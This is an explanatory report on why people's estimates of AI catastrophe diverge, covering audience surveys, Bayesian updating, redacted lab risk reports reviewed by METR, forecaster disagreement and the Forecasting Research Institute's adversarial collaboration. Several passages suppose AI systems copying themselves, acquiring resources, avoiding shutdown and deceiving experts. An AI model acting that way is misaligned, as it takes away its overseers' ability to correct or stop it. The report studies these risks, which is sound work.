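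| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern in the table is what we would expect if the talk gave newcomers information that others already had. For people who knew a little about the subject and started near 50%, a rise of 12 points is about 0.7 bits of evidence. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% who moved down were two people.

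Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the talk, which fits this explanation badly. If hearing the arguments raises estimates and the effect lasts, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. They did not, and after the talk the newcomers' estimates were higher. The effect of a talk may fade, or people who keep reading may find counterarguments that cancel it. It's also possible that newcomers who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title are unusually worried to begin with. Some people may also have raised their estimates because the speaker clearly thought they should.

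The likelihood ratios in this study compare hypotheses about how the audience behaved, so they are not evidence about AI. The largest, 3,734 to 1, comes from the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 of them upwards. That split is 3,734 times as probable if each person who changed had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up as it would be if up and down were equally likely. The calculation takes the 29 in 35 from the data itself, so it is the most favourable comparison available. Among people with little familiarity, nine moved up and none moved down, which gives a ratio of 512, or two to the ninth power.

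The correct multiplier for the odds of catastrophe is close to 1, because a skilled speaker could move a Harvard audience whether or not AI will eventually kill anyone. Someone who started at 1% and wrongly multiplied the odds by 3,734 would end at 97%.

### Learning an argument

The shift in newcomers' estimates raises a more general problem. A newcomer who knew that talks like this raise newcomers' estimates by 12 points could add 12 points without attending. Under Bayes' rule, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold tomorrow, so anyone who can predict which way they will change their mind should already have changed it. Real people can often make such predictions about arguments, because arguments are a different kind of thing from observations.

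Testing whether a model deceives its testers produces new evidence, because the test could have come out either way, whereas hearing an argument helps people see what their existing beliefs imply. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from an argument, because it would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. An explanation of instrumental convergence, for example, would give it no new information, since it would have considered a wide range of goals and noticed that a system can reach nearly all of them more easily if it stays switched on.

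Two people who know the same facts about AI can disagree because one has worked through an implication that the other has not. Similarly, the rules of chess and the position of the pieces determine whether White can force a win, but a player may need an hour of thought to see it. During that hour, the player's confidence that White can force a win may reasonably rise from 50% to 90% without any new observation.

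In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes going through this process. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers's main argument at the time was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and it wasn't clear that it could have any. He now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that occurs to people as soon as they think about the subject. The second layer consists of the standard replies, the third of replies to those, and so on. He compares his earlier position to that of climate deniers who repeat a point anyone can find answered online in two seconds.

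The change was partly in his circumstances. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, announced a move into AI safety after winning a Fields Medal, and asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he should be, and then decided to think harder about it. He read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

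Gowers was also learning facts, so he is not a pure example of someone moved by argument. When he started an earlier draft, he had read nothing detailed about what he calls "the Hugging Face incident" and didn't know about some of its more disturbing aspects. He writes that he is still "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position.

His essay is also good evidence that concern and reading affect each other. Gowers had resisted learning about the subject because he suspected it might be serious and feared that learning about it would leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Most people would instead picture a sceptic who is unfamiliar with the literature as someone who finds the subject silly.

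Because the arguments come in layers, it is hard to predict how more information would change someone's estimate. A first-layer argument against catastrophe lowers the estimate, the reply raises it again, and an answer to the reply may lower it once more. Two honest people who started with the same estimate can therefore disagree because they stopped at different layers. A single talk usually introduces newcomers to one more layer, which moves their estimate in the direction the speaker prefers.

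People who know the limits of their own judgment can still treat an argument as evidence by asking how often they would meet one this convincing if its conclusion were false. Suppose a newcomer hears a skilled speaker make the case for catastrophe and can't answer it. The chance of that might be 95% if the conclusion is true and 80% if it is false, because a skilled speaker will usually defeat a newcomer either way. The ratio is about 1.2, or a quarter of a bit of evidence. For a specialist who knows the usual objections but hears a new argument, the chances of having no answer might be 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4, or 2 bits. On these invented figures, being unable to answer an argument should move specialists more than newcomers. At Harvard, newcomers moved most, but the specialists had probably heard the case before and so should not have counted it again.

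When a disagreement is split into differences in priors and differences in likelihood ratios, an argument that only one person has heard acts like a private fact. It appears as a difference in likelihood ratios, which may vanish once the other person hears the argument. Unlike most private facts, though, the arguments about AI are publicly available.

### What only the companies know

Some evidence about AI is private. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable model for internal use, so outsiders couldn't test it and had to rely on what the company or its chosen reviewers told them.

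Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 report on the risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it said was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who had read only the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3.

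METR published three reviews of Anthropic's evidence that autumn, with different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, so readers could see all of the review but not the internal version. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though on balance they agreed with the company's verdict on risk.

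Redactions mattered more in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. The public can read that conclusion in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

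How much companies withhold varies a good deal between assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to the reviewers' conclusions except where noted.

A reader who trusts METR can recover part of the missing evidence from its conclusion. If competent reviewers saw the data and concluded that progress had doubled, their conclusion is itself evidence. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem makes this idea exact under strong assumptions. But the data was ambiguous, so the published conclusion is a poor substitute for it, and people with access to the same private data could still disagree. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Lorica reports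 that the estimated acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about what the August evidence implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up below a factor of 2. The estimates are so close to the threshold that a small difference in judgement changes whether the models count as having crossed it.

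Secrets like these probably explain only a small part of the spread in P(doom). If private knowledge were the main cause, we would expect insiders' estimates to differ clearly from everyone else's. Amodei and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and presumably know as much about its unreleased models as anyone. Yet Amodei's 10% to 25% is no higher than many outsiders' estimates, and Yampolskiy, whose estimate is among the most extreme, is a university academic. This comparison is crude, because people who thought catastrophe nearly certain might refuse to work at an AI company, and those who stay have reasons to be hopeful.

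Most of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November also concerns speed. Speed matters a great deal to an estimate for 2030, but differences in timing explained only about 6% of the variation in the Summit attendees' estimates for 2100. Private evidence about whether a company can control its models would be more directly relevant to long-run estimates.

### How economists tell the sources apart

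Professional forecasters of economic growth also have different beliefs and different information, but they leave much better records. Every month the firm Consensus Economics asks them to predict growth for the current year and the next, so each year's growth receives up to 24 forecasts from the same person before the year ends. Lahiri and Sheng used these records for seven industrialised countries. In their model, each forecaster revises like this:

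new forecast = w × old forecast + (1 − w) × own reading of the news

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is high for people who trust their old forecast or distrust the news. Although the news is public, two people can disagree because they began with different forecasts, use different weights, or differ on whether the news is good or bad.

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 1%, another expects 3%, and both give their old forecasts a weight of 0.8. New figures come out, and both think they point to 2%. Their forecasts become 1.2% and 2.8%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. If the optimist instead thinks the figures point to 3%, the forecasts become 1.2% and 3%. The gap is then 1.8 points, of which 1.6 come from the starting forecasts and 0.2 from their different readings of the new figures.

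This separation is possible because forecasters revise their forecasts repeatedly. With a weight of 0.8, only 11% of the original gap is left after ten revisions. If two forecasters are still far apart by then, new differences must have kept arising from their weights or their reading of the news. At the shortest horizon, Lahiri and Sheng attributed only about 30% of the disagreement to initial beliefs and the rest to these new differences.

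A forecast of growth needs a separate weight because a belief about growth has two parts, a best guess and a degree of confidence in it. A belief about a yes-or-no event such as AI catastrophe is a single probability. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, somebody who distrusts the news assigns it likelihood ratios closer to 1, so no separate weight is needed.

Lahiri and Sheng assumed that the news was public, so if one forecaster had a private source, their method would count its effect as an unusual interpretation of public figures. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, tested for private information by comparing long and short horizons. They used the same firm's surveys on American growth and inflation, and measured how widely the forecasts differed at each horizon, from two years down to one month.

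In their model, each forecaster has some private information about the economy and a personal belief about its long-run behaviour. Private information about this month's sales helps to predict this year's growth but is almost no help in predicting growth two years away, so sensible forecasters should ignore it at long horizons and rely on their long-run beliefs. If forecasters differed only in their information, they would nearly agree about the distant future and disagree more about the near future.

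Patton and Timmermann found that economic forecasters disagreed most at the longest horizons, and that their differences persisted from year to year. They concluded that different information could not explain the disagreement, and that forecasters must have different prior beliefs or different models of the economy. The differences were largest in recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on their priors.

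Economic growth tends to return to an average, so this month's news soon stops mattering to a forecast. The same is mostly true of private information about the speed of AI progress. A secret benchmark result from October 2026 would be more useful for predicting 2027 than the end of the century. But a discovery that advanced systems cannot be controlled would matter as much for 2100 as for 2030, so a person who knew of it would have good reason to disagree with everyone else about the distant future.

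The 2022 tournament figures don't provide the missing test either, because the forecasts were all made at one time and concerned different events. Extinction by 2030 is a much narrower possibility than extinction by 2100. The economists, by contrast, followed forecasts of one target as its date approached and news arrived. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts was smaller for 2100 (3.0 bits) than for 2030 (7.6 bits), which looks like the reverse of the economists' pattern but isn't comparable with it.

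### Asking the same experts again

LEAP, which runs in monthly waves, comes closer to what the economists had. Its organisers asked how large an effect AI would have on human society by 2040 in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

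The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change as momentous as the rise of humans. Participants divided their probability among the levels, so each person's answer gives an expected level.

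| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates, and the gap between them roughly halved over nine months in which they had access to the same news. The same people answered both times, so a change in the sample can't explain this. The narrowing suggests that superforecasters had lower expectations for AI's impact and that public events brought them closer to the experts. By the eighth wave the two groups also largely agreed about timing. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

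Individual participants were less consistent. While 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The same nine months of news could have made some people more impressed with AI and others less. But people also give slightly different answers when asked a hard question twice, and two waves can't show how many of these changes reflected a real change of mind.

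Two waves are also too few to separate the weight people give their old forecasts from how they read the news. A participant who moves from 7.0 to 7.2 may have given the old forecast a weight of 0.9 and read the news as pointing to level 9, or given it a weight of 0.8 and read the news as pointing to level 8. Lahiri and Sheng could distinguish such cases because they had many revisions of each forecast and many target years. LEAP has a single target, which is still 14 years away and barely closer than it was in the first wave.

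News can even arrive during a survey wave. On 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The best such result when the wave opened had been an hour and a half, and the panel's median forecasts for the best result by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Participants who answered this question in April therefore had different evidence from those who answered it on the last day.

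The largest limitation is that a more important technology is not necessarily more dangerous. A person could move from level 8 to level 9 because they expect AI to cure most diseases, or because they expect it to escape human control. The narrowing gap shows that people with different starting points can respond to shared evidence about what AI can do, but it does not show whether they would also converge on the probability of catastrophe. The catastrophe question from LEAP's ninth wave would suit this kind of analysis better, if the organisers asked the same people often enough to see how they respond to several separate pieces of news.

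## What happened when sceptics and concerned experts examined the question together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and had them argue. In the first attempt, the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, despite incentives to share the best arguments. The superforecasters and experts often made similar forecasts on short-range questions. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, a small difference compared with the eightfold gap between their median probabilities of extinction.

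Some readers of the results suspected the discussion had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that people commented less as the months went by.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and closer supervision. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

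### Who took part and what they did

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The organisers expected everyone in this group to put the probability above 10%, but three started at 10% or lower.

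Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, while none of the concerned experts were recruited as superforecasters, so a difference between the groups could come from forecasting habits as easily as from beliefs about AI.

Before the discussions began, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, on why this century might be the most important in history. The two groups then argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The institute paid participants by the hour, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

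The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. If everyone chose to become a digital being, that would not count.

Some readers thought this definition too narrow, and one estimated that extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of an extremely bad outcome. The organisers had partly anticipated this problem by also asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned, or 5.5 bits apart. This gap is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe but still very wide, so the two sides were not just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

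### How far the estimates moved

| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start (median) | End (median) | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Gap between medians | 8.4 bits | 7.7 bits | |

Outside events account for some of the 0.7 bits of narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the risk more seriously than some participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Discussion influenced another, who went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility of an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone.

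Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The largest genuine change came from someone who began at one in 100 million. On a call, this participant guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that it might already be too low. The participant multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". This hundredfold increase, equivalent to 6.6 bits, did not affect the group's median.

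Another sceptic corrected a typing error, changing the recorded estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but remembered the mistaken figure as one in ten million. A difference of several bits between probabilities this small may mean very little.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom convert anyone. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and found that they rarely gave up their original theory, but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Those scholars had run new experiments together, and their projects were all finished or nearly so. The AI participants had no new data of their own, so they had even less reason to change their views.

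The way the sceptics were chosen also made them less likely to change their views. The organisers picked people whose estimates were still below 1% after four months of argument in the tournament, which excluded anyone those arguments had persuaded. The result is therefore compatible with the Harvard talk having shifted newcomers' views.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

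To test for poor engagement, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched fairly well. Sceptics had argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theory. Concerned participants listed much the same points when asked for the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain why concerned people expect AI systems to seek power and companies to cut corners. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, wrote in the voice of a concerned participant and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

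This is good evidence that few participants were unaware of the other side's arguments, but weaker evidence that participants understood those arguments in depth. People can summarise an argument without seeing why it works, and some participants said that the other group misunderstood them. In their summary, the organisers say they found "moderate evidence" against poor engagement, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, especially since the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics.

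### How to measure a crux

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happens by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled fairly soon and whose answers would change someone's long-run estimate. The organisers turned the most promising into precise questions. For each one, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Their probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen can be calculated from those two numbers and their current estimate.

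The first measure, value of information, is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI systems will be copying themselves and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the person would raise their estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 15.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the original 20%.

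The size of each change depends on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For someone who moves from probability p to probability q, the expected improvement in log score, judged from the new position, is

gain = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With base-10 logarithms, the gain is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to the same person, so the crux has about 2% of the maximum possible value.

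Because the score is weighted by probability, a shocking event scores low if the person thinks it very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect their estimates to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose that Ann puts catastrophe at 1% and Ben puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They differ because Ann gives the explosion a 1% chance and Ben gives it 44%. In 2030 they will agree almost completely whether or not the explosion has happened, so the question has nearly the highest possible value of discrimination.

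Rosenberg and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of what each person would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. They calculate the pair's disagreement now, and what it would be if the event happened and if it did not. They then average the last two figures, weighted by a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, and subtract that average from the current disagreement. A positive result means that the pair expect to converge, and a negative one means that they expect to move further apart.

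### The best shared crux

No question was expected to bring the real participants nearly as close together as the economic explosion brings Ann and Ben. The best one was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". One of the two versions of this question was expected to produce the most convergence for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question was the best for seven pairs.

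The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 |
| Catastrophe, if found | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 |
| Catastrophe, if not found | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 |

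If evaluators report these capabilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will converge only if the evaluators find nothing. Using the compromise probability of 22% for the finding, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. The expected reduction on the log-score measure is 5.35%, which is the source of the study's headline figure of about 5%. Measured in bits, the reduction is smaller, about 0.1 out of 7.2.

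Blake thinks the finding fairly plausible but unimportant. The median sceptic, by contrast, gave it only a 1% chance but expected to raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. That would narrow the gap between the two groups' medians from 8.4 bits to 5.0, but the sceptics considered the finding so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it never came.

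Very low estimates limit how much forecasters can expect any question to change their minds. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that their estimate will be 1% or above in 2030, because a greater chance would already put today's estimate above 0.1%. Much of what people disagree about may also happen in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

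The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The organisers didn't ask what participants would think if several alarming things happened together, which might well be the case. If AI systems can evade shutdown, they are also more likely to deceive experts or write and release their own successors. The combined effect could be much larger than 5%, but nobody can calculate it from these answers.

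People also may not know how they would react. When participants had ten minutes to think about the two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant expected to raise their estimate to 37% if they happened. When participants had an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to predict that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because of the political response to GPT-4.

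### Reading the same event in opposite ways

Several popular subjects of debate were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% up to 2030, that AI had become a partisan issue, or that the government had made companies test their systems before release.

Faster growth over a longer period mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe. They estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took explosive growth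 as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as a sign that AI had become capable enough to be dangerous.

These are differences in likelihoods, and they do not follow the division between the two groups. Among the concerned experts, six thought explosive economic growth would be reassuring and five thought it would be alarming. So even if everyone had started from the same prior, news of such growth would have moved some of their estimates apart.

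Some of the differences may come from people picturing different events. When told that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system holding out against a government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that technically fits the question's wording. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that these two people could react identically to the same actual event. Their apparent disagreement over likelihoods would then come from their priors, that is, from how much weight they give each scenario, as in the earlier example of deception and misuse.

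The question that drove the groups furthest apart was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) would halve their own estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Concerned participants gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate of catastrophe to 6% if it happened. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. One, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

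Sceptics learned most from the corresponding question about superforecasters. Each group would therefore be most influenced by a change of mind among people like themselves. A change of mind by people whose judgement you trust is itself evidence, so this influence need not be conformity. But it makes evidence harder to share, since a respected researcher's change of mind is strong evidence to only one side. Each group had only eleven people, so most of the finer rankings of cruxes could be due to chance. The rankings of these two questions, however, changed little when the organisers resampled the participants.

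### Can anyone write better questions?

The weak results might reflect poor questions. In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way of writing them. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name plausible events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Interviewees could then say what would matter next if the first event happened, which produced a branching tree of conditions. The interviews yielded 75 questions.

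Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then rated the questions by value of information. For comparison, they also rated the ten AI questions with the most users on two forecasting websites. Among questions settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

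The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would do serious administrative harm, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. It provided only 3.55% of the information that certainty about extinction would, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Doing better than the websites' questions at predicting extinction is a modest achievement, because people usually follow those questions out of interest in the events themselves.

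The ratings also come from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical and had to judge remote possibilities quickly. McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions by how much an individual would learn from the answers, which is different from how much the answers would reduce disagreement between opponents. The interviews do suggest looking for shared cruxes among questions about concrete harm from AI, which both experts and superforecasters found informative. Questions about alignment appealed mainly to experts.

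### Agreement about the far future

The participants in the adversarial collaboration agreed on much more when they looked beyond 2100. Both groups also thought very capable AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

The two groups differed over what would follow. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and thought that robots would lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful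 AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a deliberate decision.

The sceptics and the concerned experts gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that one of a broad set of outcomes would occur within a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. But the two groups expected these outcomes at very different times.

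| At least one of these outcomes | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The two sides disagree about more than timing. At the end of the project, their medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 7.7 bits apart. For the broad set of outcomes by the same date, they were 2.7 bits apart, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces the gap to 0.6 bits. So about five bits of the apparent agreement come from counting more kinds of disaster and about two from allowing more time.

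The groups may also have had different disasters in mind. The sceptics' median probability that powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the concerned group's was 12%. But the sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in a way that makes life much worse, at 4% compared with 2%. Two people can both answer "30%" when one expects misery and the other expects extinction.

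### Differences that go beyond AI

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned experts thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

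A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of every step needed for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of every step needed for humanity to survive. If there are four steps and each has an even chance, the first method gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 94%. The result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default, which no fact about AI models settles.

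Concerned participants were also more willing than sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics had seen too many such arguments fail and preferred to wait for demonstrations.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the participants began with different priors and then received little new evidence, since reading other people's comments doesn't reveal much about what AI will do. If the participants' beliefs in April 2023 are treated as their priors, nearly all of the final gap is a difference in priors. That result was almost inevitable, because two months of discussion gave the participants few observations to interpret and so little room for differences in likelihoods to appear. Their starting forecasts of 0.10% and 25% also reflected years of reading about AI, so the study can't separate their earliest assumptions from how they had interpreted the evidence since.

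The exercise makes it much less plausible that these 22 people disagreed because one side had not heard the other's arguments. Their answers about future events also show that the groups would still be far apart after learning the result of the best test they could devise together. On the figures for Blake and Yael, at least 6.9 of the 7.2 bits separating them would remain whichever way the test came out.

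It is unclear how much of this is reasoning. The organisers had sorted the participants into camps, and each camp knew what its members were supposed to think. One sceptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, doubled an estimate only because most other people's were higher. The organisers also noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and they wondered whether personality affects views on AI risk. They didn't measure personality. Even if they had, they could not have separated its effects from those of professional training, because one side was superforecasters and the other AI specialists.

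## Where do the different starting points come from, and can one be better than another?

In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned experts each thought the other side was making the extraordinary claim. Which claim seems extraordinary depends on what a person already expects, and few people explain how they arrived at their expectations. Those who do usually cite past cases that resemble AI, or beliefs about what kind of thing an AI system is. Some also present a calculation, and the way they set it up can change the result more than a year of news does.

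### Which past cases resemble AI?

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at how often similar drivers have crashed. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class.

A popular starting point for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is the record of earlier predictions that humanity was doomed. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) includes religious prophecies, Malthusian forecasts, and warnings about nuclear weapons, climate change and worldwide totalitarian rule. None has come true. Laplace's rule turns such a record into a probability by adding one to the number of times the event happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first sum by the second. With 98 failed predictions and no successes, the rule gives the next prediction a 1 in 100 chance of coming true.

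That figure depends on putting warnings about AI in the same class as prophecies of Judgement Day. A year later, Robins no longer grouped them together, arguing that most of the prophets knew little about the science they were warning about, whereas Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers have warned about AI. He preferred the class of cases in which leading experts said that their own field's inventions might cause extinction, and the only other case he could find was nuclear weapons. With no catastrophe in that one case, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of catastrophe from AI, though nuclear weapons still exist and could yet cause one.

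The usual argument for a high starting point compares humans with other species. Carlsmith (2021) describes it using chimpanzees in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Humans now control what happens to chimpanzees, and on this argument that is because humans are more intelligent, since they are not stronger. If we count that as one takeover in one case, Laplace's rule gives a 67% probability of takeover in the next case.

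| Reference class | Catastrophes | Laplace's rule | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of doom (invented count) | 0 of 98 | 1% | −6.6 bits |
| Experts warning about their own field | 0 of 1 | 33% | −1.0 bit |
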